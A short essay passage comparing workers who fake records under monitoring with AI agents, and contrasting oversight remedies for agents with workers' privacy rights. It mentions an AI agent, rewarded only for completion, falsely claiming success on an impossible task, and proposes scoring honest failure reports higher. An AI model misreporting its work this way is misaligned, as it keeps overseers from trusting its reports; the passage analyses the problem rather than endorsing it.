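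Part of the fairness argument carries over. A worksite supervisor with a bad connection may upload an old photograph so that labourers get their full wage. Similarly, an AI agent that scores well only by completing a task may claim success when the task is impossible. Developers can reduce this pressure by scoring an honest report of failure above a false report of success. That would stop the measurement from rewarding false reports, though it would not remove an unwanted aim.

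Remedies that suit AI agents may also be wrong for people. A developer can record everything an agent writes, delete its memory and run it again from the same point. But workers have a right to privacy and to organise, and a French court limited Amazon's storage of data from workers' scanners.
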